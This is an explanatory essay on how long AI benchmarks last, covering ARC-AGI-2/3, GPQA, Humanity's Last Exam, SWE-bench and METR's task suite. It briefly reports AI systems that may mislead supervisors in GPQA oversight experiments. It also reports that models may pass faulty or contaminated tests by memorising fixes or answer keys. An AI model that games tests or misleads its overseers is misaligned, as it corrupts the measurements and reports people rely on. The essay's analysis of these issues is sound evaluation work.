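The winner of the 2025 contest scored less than half as much as Poetiq's system. Contestants had four modest graphics chips and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. The computing was worth about $50 per entry, or roughly 20 cents per puzzle. At Poetiq's prices, $50 would not have covered two puzzles. Contestants also had no internet access, which ruled out the large commercial models because those run only on their owners' computers.

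The winning team, NVARC, therefore had to use a small model. According to NVIDIA, where both members worked, they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on large numbers of artificial puzzles. They then used test-time training, as the leading teams had done in 2024.

The contest entries were competitive for their cost. In April 2025, o4-mini at medium effort scored 2.3% at $0.23 per puzzle, about a tenth of NVARC's score for slightly more money. This comparison somewhat favors NVARC, because o4-mini was several months older and could do many other things. Still, the gap between 24% and 54% mostly reflects how much the two groups could spend.

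Case and Danger reached 31.53% on the 2026 contest leaderboard by combining NVARC's entry with a program search that used no neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). The search alone scored 13.33% on the public set, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Removing the puzzles solved in 2020 had defeated the old search programs, but this new one could still solve some of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

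The final results, released on 4 December 2026, were far higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set with open-source programs that run offline. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The gap between the top contest score and the best commercial result shrank from 30 points to less than five in a year.

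ARC-AGI-2 lasted about nineteen months under contest conditions, and the organisers did not have to carry the bonus over to 2027. They had correctly expected cheap solutions to take longer than expensive ones, but the delay was less than a year.

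## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

By early 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 85%. On 25 March, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grid puzzles with turn-based computer games. The games come with no stated rules or aims, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI.

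### How the games work

ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers ruled out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to avoid resembling existing video games.

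In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that a picture in the top left corner is the pattern to reproduce. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine ideas from earlier levels. The model's prompt tells it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit an action.

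ARC Prize published 25 of the games, kept 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserved the other 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics, whereas the sets in ARC-AGI-2 were closely matched.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. Thinking and running tools don't count as actions. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they took, and uses the middle person's count as the baseline, h. If a model finishes level l in a actions, its score for the level is

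$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The paper's formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of up to 132% on a level, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give a maximum of 115%.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the model finishes the first k, the game score is

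$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{1+2+\dots+n}\right).$$

The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The total score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels, the number that the paper uses in its own examples:

| Level (and weight) | Baseline actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
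|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (156% before the cap) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.05, and the weights add up to 15, so the model scores 53.7%. Without level 5, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible, because finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But a model stopped on level 2 also can't play the later levels, which carry most of the weight. Because of the limit, a model that finished every level would score at least 4%, so a score below 1% means the model failed to finish most of the levels.

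### Which people scored 100%

As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% human score meant only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game had finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and testers finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

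*momom2's Shortform* called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. It also objected that the cap hides superhuman play, making the score close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches the best human.

The first complaint is partly fair, because 48% would have been a fairer figure to compare with the models' scores. But the gap was still enormous. The original scoring was also stricter, using the second-best player as the baseline and capping each level at 100%. ARC Prize then found that, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that baseline impossible to match. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) says it switched to the median player and raised the cap on 14 April. This added only about half a percentage point to scores.

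### What the designers expected

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the designers' clearest prediction. Before the launch, they hypothesized that action efficiency would continue to separate humans from AI. The foundation thought that even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person.

The designers did not say how long ARC-AGI-3 would last, but their plans suggest they expected about a year. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) summarises a launch-day interview in which Knoop said that work on a fourth version had begun and that the foundation had plans for a fifth. The foundation intended to release one new version a year for the next two years if AI progress justified it.

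Chollet's forecast for AGI implies a similar pace. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-generated summary of a Y Combinator interview, puts AGI around 2030, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. That would mean three or four more versions in roughly four years. The summary gives the date as both "by 2030" and "as early as 2030", which are different forecasts. Secondhand reports that he expects AGI in the early 2030s fit the second wording better. Because the summary isn't a transcript, it is better evidence for the rough date than for his confidence in it.

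Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, expected the test to last much longer. In *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he told Push to Talk that only a system "built from a completely new paradigm" would saturate it. He said that the system's success probably wouldn't come from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and that a big AI lab wouldn't saturate the test with money and computing power. He stressed that this was his personal view.

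### The scores

All the scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, best of four models | 0.50% | Standard harness |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard harness |
| 1 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | About $10,000 for the run |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | High reasoning effort |
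| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness, about $26,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Harness that preserved reasoning, about $19,000 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Harness not listed |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Harness not listed |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Harness not listed |

Claude Opus 5 made the first large jump in score, four months after the launch. GPT-6 Astra passed 85% on 2 September, 161 days after the launch, though only with the second harness. The release plans had implied a year, which is more than twice as long.

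The early models failed in ways that suggest they didn't understand the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its sixth action that one key rotated the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. Of the 11 people who tried that game, 8 finished it.

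Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Pong or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Winning a level could also reinforce a wrong theory of the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, and it never recovered from its mistake.

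Later models were better at turning what they saw into rules. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 treated the screen as objects and systems instead of pictures, though it still committed to a wrong sub-goal. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The model translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

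By November, ARC-AGI-3 could barely separate the leading models from one another, but it still separated them from weaker ones. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which are made up of grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which is made up of games.

### OpenAI's July experiment

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had beaten the commercial game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked at the replays and found two problems with the official harness, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

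First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn, although it could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 grids fit. In one public game, people needed about 50 actions to complete a single level.

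OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One retained the reasoning between actions. The other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

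The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a comparison that many readers made. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% don't show which model is better, because the first score was for the easier public games and the second was for the semi-private ones.

### Should every model get the same minimal harness?

ARC Prize replied that it tested all models in the same way, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. It also had evidence that a harness could make a model look more capable than it was. Before the launch, researchers had built harnesses for three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

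The foundation concluded that such harnesses mostly add human ingenuity, which doesn't carry over to new games. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk that a smarter model should need less of a harness and that AGI "is not going to need a harness at all".

But the Duke result was also evidence, months before the launch, that poor memory was holding models back on at least some games. The harness let the model run code to look up and reorganise its history, and the model solved all three public games then available in about as many actions as people needed.

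Kamradt's own rule also favours OpenAI. He said that instructions or tools in front of a model's programming interface didn't count, but that anything behind it did if the company sold it to the public and hadn't designed it for the test. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. OpenAI had built them for ordinary long tasks, and they contain no advice about playing games. Human testers also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so taking that ability away from a model makes the comparison with people less fair, even if it treats all the models alike.

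The best argument for the minimal harness is that it measures something different. A model has to decide what to write down, and its notes have to be good enough to continue from. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage this, and the results for GPT-6 Astra show how much it matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
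| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, higher effort settings generally raised the score, presumably because the model had to work out so much again. When the model could keep its reasoning, the effort setting made almost no difference, and its lowest score was 34 points above the best score with the standard harness. Keeping the reasoning also made every run cheaper.

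But the harness explains only part of the rise since March. With the standard harness, the best score still rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in just over five months. ARC Prize now publishes both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the second harness the Provider Adapter. Publishing both is sensible, since a buyer wants to know what a model can do as its maker sells it, while a researcher may want models tested under identical conditions.

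### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes testers who failed. These results support momom2's complaint about the cap. A model that uses half as many actions as the baseline would score 400% on the level without the cap, but it gets 115%, so the score can't show how far ahead of people it is.

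ARC Prize accepted that Astra had surpassed human action efficiency on the test. ARC Prize's hypothesis still held for brute-force methods, but frontier models generally needed about as many actions as a person once they understood how a game worked. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next, which may explain its efficiency.

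Astra was still much more expensive than a person. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop announced a limit of $10,000 per run at the launch, and all twelve Astra runs in the table exceeded it.

Donkers had ruled out that a big lab's commercial language model would beat the test, but OpenAI's Astra did. Letting the same model keep its reasoning and summarise its history raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and those changes are hardly a new paradigm. He could still argue that Astra itself contains some new idea that OpenAI hasn't described.

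ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but declined to call it AGI, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Donkers had already told Push to Talk in the spring that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, though an unsolved one would show that it hadn't. Kamradt had also argued that we didn't have AGI because people could solve these problems and AI couldn't, and had called that claim falsifiable. Since September, the foundation has needed a different test to make that argument, and it is now considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

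## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: hard questions written by experts

Unlike the ARC-AGI tests, which need almost no specialist knowledge, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) need a great deal of it. GPQA, short for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A", appeared in November 2023, and HLE followed in January 2025. Both consist of academic questions written by experts, with short answers that a computer can mark.

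GPQA's designers wanted to study something other than AI progress, and HLE's designers thought models might answer half of their questions within a year. Neither group promised that its test would last, although both tests are reputed to have been built to last, GPQA because it held out fairly long and HLE because of its name.

### Experts, outsiders and GPT-4

For GPQA, David Rein and seven colleagues had specialists write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered and criticised each question, and the writer could then revise it. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions, with free use of the web. A physicist might attempt the chemistry questions, for example. The questions are called "Google-proof" because such people usually can't find the answers by searching.

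Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts scored 65% and outsiders 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Outsiders did only a little better, even with web access. In the designers' tests, the best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly above the outsiders and far below the experts.

Experts scored only 65% on questions written by other experts, partly because some of them made mistakes and probably also because some questions were faulty. The designers also selected a stricter set, GPQA Diamond, of 198 questions that the checking experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. Developers usually report scores on Diamond. The 65% and 34% come from the larger collection, so they are only a rough baseline for Diamond.

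The designers chose the Diamond questions by comparing how two groups of people answered them. They did not filter out questions that GPT-4 could answer, which is one reason the starting score was well above zero.

### Supervising an AI that knows more than you do

Rein explained the test's purpose in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. He had been thinking about scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check an AI system's work when the task takes a very long time or needs expertise they don't have.

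Researchers can use GPQA to test solutions to that problem. For example, they can give a physicist a chemistry question, along with advice from an AI system that may be mistaken or trying to mislead. People answering questions outside their field score about 34% on their own. If a method of supervision works, such as having two AI systems argue for different answers, their scores should rise towards the experts' level. Researchers can measure the rise because experts have already established the right answers.

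This kind of experiment needs questions that outsiders can't look up and an answer key that people can trust, but AI systems don't have to fail the questions. The experiment is more realistic when the AI knows more than the person supervising it. GPQA can therefore still serve Rein's original purpose after a model scores 95%, even though it is then nearly useless for ranking models.

That may be why the designers don't appear to have published a forecast of how long GPQA would stay hard for models. In the interview, Rein counted GPQA among the benchmarks that models saturate and researchers then have to replace.

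### Diamond from 39% to 96%

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | Designers' run, larger collection |
| September 2024 | o1 | About 78% | OpenAI's figure |
| December 2024 | o3, version before release | 87.7% | OpenAI's figure |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | OpenAI's figure |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | OpenAI's figure |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis' run |

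Under the scoring rule, GPQA lasted about ten months. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 had beaten experts with PhDs on the Diamond questions. This was also the first large jump in scores. Three months later, o3 passed 85% on the same day it set its records on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1.

However, the rule dates the end of this test much too early. An expert baseline of 65% leaves about a third of the scale above it, and the test continued to distinguish between models in that range for another year. Greg Burnham puts the saturation of GPQA in the winter of 2025, two years after its release, and later scores support him. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists results that developers reported up to the following spring. The best five lie between 93.6% and 94.4%, a gap of less than two questions. Those scores give a saturation of 0.99 out of 1 on Akhtar and colleagues' index.

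By May 2026, Epoch AI credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but considered it clearly saturated. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models and keeps its independent ranking, which has a top score of 95.45%, only as an archive.

### What the costly review bought

In his interview with Epoch AI, Burnham attributed GPQA's two years to the effort put into it. He said many experts had reviewed each question and tried to answer one another's, which was expensive but in his view worth it. He contrasted GPQA with some supposedly hard mathematics tests that were completely saturated when o1 came out.

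FrontierMath's Tier 4 took research mathematicians a great deal of work and lasted eleven months, while MATH, which drew its problems from existing school competitions, lasted about three years. Effort alone therefore can't explain how long a benchmark lasts. The type of question and the release date probably matter at least as much.

But the review did produce a reliable answer key. A model can score 96.3% only if almost all the official answers are right or it makes the same mistakes as the experts. With the original FrontierMath's error rate, GPQA scores would have levelled off near 60%, and people might have called the benchmark saturated a year earlier. Careful checking kept GPQA usable at the top of the scale, where the leading models of 2025 scored.

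The record rose by only 5.5 points, or about eleven questions, between o3 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. For much of GPQA's second year, models that had already outscored the experts differed only slightly from one another.

### An exam that models had to fail

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built HLE with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU and MATH, was one of HLE's senior authors. Models had saturated MMLU by then, and the organisers wanted a test that was just as broad but much harder.

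*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and an offer of co-authorship. About four in ten questions are mathematical. The others vary widely. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating an inscription on a Roman tombstone.

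Before contributors could submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, software tested it on several leading models. Questions without images were tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for example by adding answer options. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

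In the organisers' tests of the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers had used both models to filter out questions they could answer, so these scores came largely from chance, such as a lucky guess or a correct answer on a second try. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design and warn that small changes near zero mean little. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, told The Transcript Desk that choosing tasks because current models fail them makes a later surge in scores much more likely.

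### What "last" meant

The organisers designed Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". A closed-ended question has one definite answer that a marker can check, so the exam excludes essays, proofs and open research. They wrote that HLE may be the last academic exam people need to give models, but that it is "far from the last benchmark for AI".

The name "Humanity's Last Exam" meant that once models could pass HLE, a harder test of the same kind would add little, and researchers should measure something else. Phan and colleagues thought a high score would show expert-level performance on such questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own or was artificial general intelligence. None of this implies that models would take long to pass the exam.

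Even the limited claim that Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would be the last benchmark of its kind looks somewhat overstated. Its organisers planned HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version that researchers could move to once models reached the ceiling of the original. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, no longer describes the exam as "final". It gives the full name as the original one and otherwise uses only the initials. It adds that the exam is meant to hasten the move to more open-ended tests, which is a more defensible aim than ending a whole category of benchmark.

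### The 50% forecast

Phan and colleagues noted that scores on recent benchmarks had risen from near zero to near perfect in a short time. They thought it plausible that models could "exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025", even though the best models were scoring only around 10% on the new exam. Hendrycks had already seen models reach high scores on MMLU and MATH, which may have made the organisers more cautious about promising that the exam would last.

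The statement gives no probability, so no outcome could strictly prove it wrong, and it concerns a score of 50%, which is far from saturation. But it includes a date and a number, so it is much easier to compare with events than MMLU's "enduring" goalpost or the GPQA paper, which gives no forecast.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Organisers' run, no tools |
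| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | 26.6% | OpenAI's figure, with web and Python |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4%, or 50.7% without image questions | xAI's figures, with tools |
| August 2025 release | GPT-5 | 25.3% | Organisers' run, no tools |
| By February 2026 | Top of the public leaderboard | About 38% | Organisers' run |

Models without tools fell short of the 50% forecast. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that every reported score was still below 30% in mid-2025. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning test, puts the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in February 2026, about a month after the forecast date.

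Tools raised scores substantially. The first large jump came within two weeks of the exam's release, from OpenAI's deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of a model in parallel, scored 50.7% on the questions without images, which are about 86% of the exam. It scored 44.4% on the full set.

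Whether tools should count is debatable. Experts normally have a library and a computer, so forbidding tools makes the exam rather artificial. The organisers had also tried to ensure that searching wouldn't help much, by looking for questions that a model could answer only with web search and removing those that people could easily find online.

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have been public since January 2025, so a model with a browser may find the answers online, and the answers may also be in a model's training data. The organisers kept a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale AI states on its leaderboard, and on the later version at Scale Labs, that it does not report any scores on that set. Until someone publishes those scores, outsiders can't tell how much of the progress on the public questions carries over to new ones.

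On the fairest reading, the organisers expected models to improve slightly faster than they did. Their forecast came true five months early if tools are allowed and the image questions are left out, and slightly late otherwise. Expecting progress too soon was unusual, since the people who made or discussed the other tests mostly expected models to take longer than they did.

### Disputed answers

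GPQA's designers had experts answer the questions before accepting them, but HLE's reviewers had a much lighter task. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes, and told reviewers they needn't check an answer if that would take longer than five. Most reviewers therefore judged whether a question looked suitable rather than whether its answer was right.

The organisers knew this was a weakness. Before the release, they had students at leading American universities solve samples of the questions in full. An audit of 200 questions helped them find common faults, which they removed or corrected across the exam. A second audit of another 200 gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%, though with a sample of that size, the true rate could easily be between 10% and 20%. After the release, they invited the public to report errors.

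In July 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for science, argued that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues commissioned a further review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%. They attributed most of the difference to how questions were counted, since their figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

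They defended the lower figure by pointing out that one reviewer often isn't enough. In several cases, a reviewer settled the answer because they knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. This is a good argument for using several reviewers and letting the question's author reply.

Their other arguments are weaker. Some answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily confirm from published work. That may make the answers hard to look up, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a model's different answer is wrong. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, although the organisers' rules call for precise questions with unambiguous answers.

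The filter probably made the problem worse, because every model is very likely to fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and that no model gave that answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that got through. As models improve, errors make up a larger share of the questions they "fail". Human reviewers then have to catch those errors, which is difficult in five minutes.

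Errors in the answer key also lower the scores, but not by enough to explain why the forecast was wrong. If all the disputed answers were wrong and no model ever matched them, a score of 38% on the whole exam would mean about 45% on the remaining questions.

Errors in the answer key matter much more at high scores. Particle.news' *Rapid AI Gains Put 'Humanity's Last Exam' Within Reach* reports that after a Gemini model reached 45.9%, the exam's developers thought leading models could approach full marks within months to about a year. One person quoted in Briefly's *AI is just one year away from beating 'Humanity's Last Exam'* thought it could happen "pretty quickly" if nothing else mattered. But with 15.4% of the answers wrong, a model that got every question right would score only about 85%. A score well above that would mean either that most of the disputed answers were correct or that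 the model had learned the answer key.

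## SWE-bench, METR's task suite and MirrorCode: tests of software work

Humanity's Last Exam depends on official answers, many of which are in dispute. Software tests avoid part of this problem, because a computer can run a model's code and check what it does. Three such tests cover very different amounts of work. In SWE-bench, from October 2023, models make small repairs to existing programs. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR published a suite of tasks that take people from a few seconds to more than a day. In MirrorCode, from 2026, models rebuild whole programs, the largest of which might take a person months.

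### Repairing real programs

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report a bug or request a feature in a post called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, which the project's maintainers may accept. The designers started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted changes that resolved an issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it.

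The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, which averages about 438,000 lines. It writes a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The grading software applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check whether the patch fixed the problem, and others (typically about 50) check that it broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The human repairs changed 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right lines.

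One issue concerned Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. When a certain setting was on, Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly. A model that the designers had trained found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on, so its version failed a test that turned the setting off. The human programmer's version checked the setting first.

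Claude 2 did best of the models the designers tested, solving 1.96% of the problems. The score was this low partly because the harness did not let the models search the code or run anything. A simple retrieval program chose files for them by matching words in the issue, and at one common setting it missed every relevant file in almost half of the problems. Even when the designers gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved only 4.8%.

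Jimenez and colleagues gave no date by which they expected models to do well. They wrote that SWE-bench's difficulty made it useful for measuring progress "in the long term". They also worried that the difficulty might discourage people building early systems, so they released an easier set of 300 problems. They expected to keep the test current by adding issues from after a model's training date. Their statements vaguely imply that they expected the test to stay hard for several years at most.

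### Verified, and why developers dropped it

In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human programmers had checked. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists the faults that led to it: overly specific tests, vague problem descriptions, and software that was hard to set up. An overly specific test might require a particular error message that the issue never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

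| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Full set, retrieval only |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | Full set, retrieval only |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified, OpenAI's figure |
| December 2024 | o3, version before release | 71.7% | Verified, OpenAI's figure |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Verified, Anthropic's figure |
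| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified, Anthropic's figure |

Scores made their first large jump during 2024, partly because models improved and unfair problems were removed. Developers had also replaced the retrieval program with agents that could search the code, run it and try again, as Jimenez and colleagues had encouraged. Under the scoring rule, the test lasted thirty months from its original release, or twenty from the release of Verified, so the designers' remark about the long term holds up fairly well.

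However, the record rose by only nine points in the fourteen months after o3, and by then developers had begun to distrust the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and judged that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training.

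Contamination was always likely, because the issues and their fixes had been public for years. Jimenez and colleagues checked for it in 2023 by comparing models' results on problems from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But every model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in either period, so the comparison could hardly have detected much contamination.

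OpenAI's figure implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so an honest solver would score at most 84% unless it happened to satisfy some of the faulty tests. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later. Either OpenAI's audit was too strict or the model had somehow learned what the faulty tests required. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that Verified saturated well below 100% and had been unsure whether 93.9% was possible.

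Many developers moved to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, but it didn't stay hard for long. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on it, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6%.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures models in units of human working time, because a percentage on SWE-bench doesn't show how much work a model can take over. It hired programmers to do its tasks and recorded how long they took. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families. Lee describes one task in which programmers took about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics chip. The hardest in the suite took about 30 hours.

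A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes people time t, the model's chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may take much more or less time than a person would.

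According to Lee's account of METR's figures, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, o1 about 40 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Unlike a percentage, this scale can compare models of very different ability and has no maximum. However, METR reached the maximum length of its tasks in early 2026.

### What happens when a model solves the longest tasks

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite.

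A simplified example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose that β is 1 and that only the suite's hardest tasks, six of 16 hours each, affect the estimate. The formula then gives a horizon of 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures.

| Hardest tasks solved | Odds of success | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 1 | 16 hours |
| 4 of 6 | 2 | 32 hours |
| 5 of 6 | 5 | 80 hours |
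| 6 of 6 | No failures | No upper limit |

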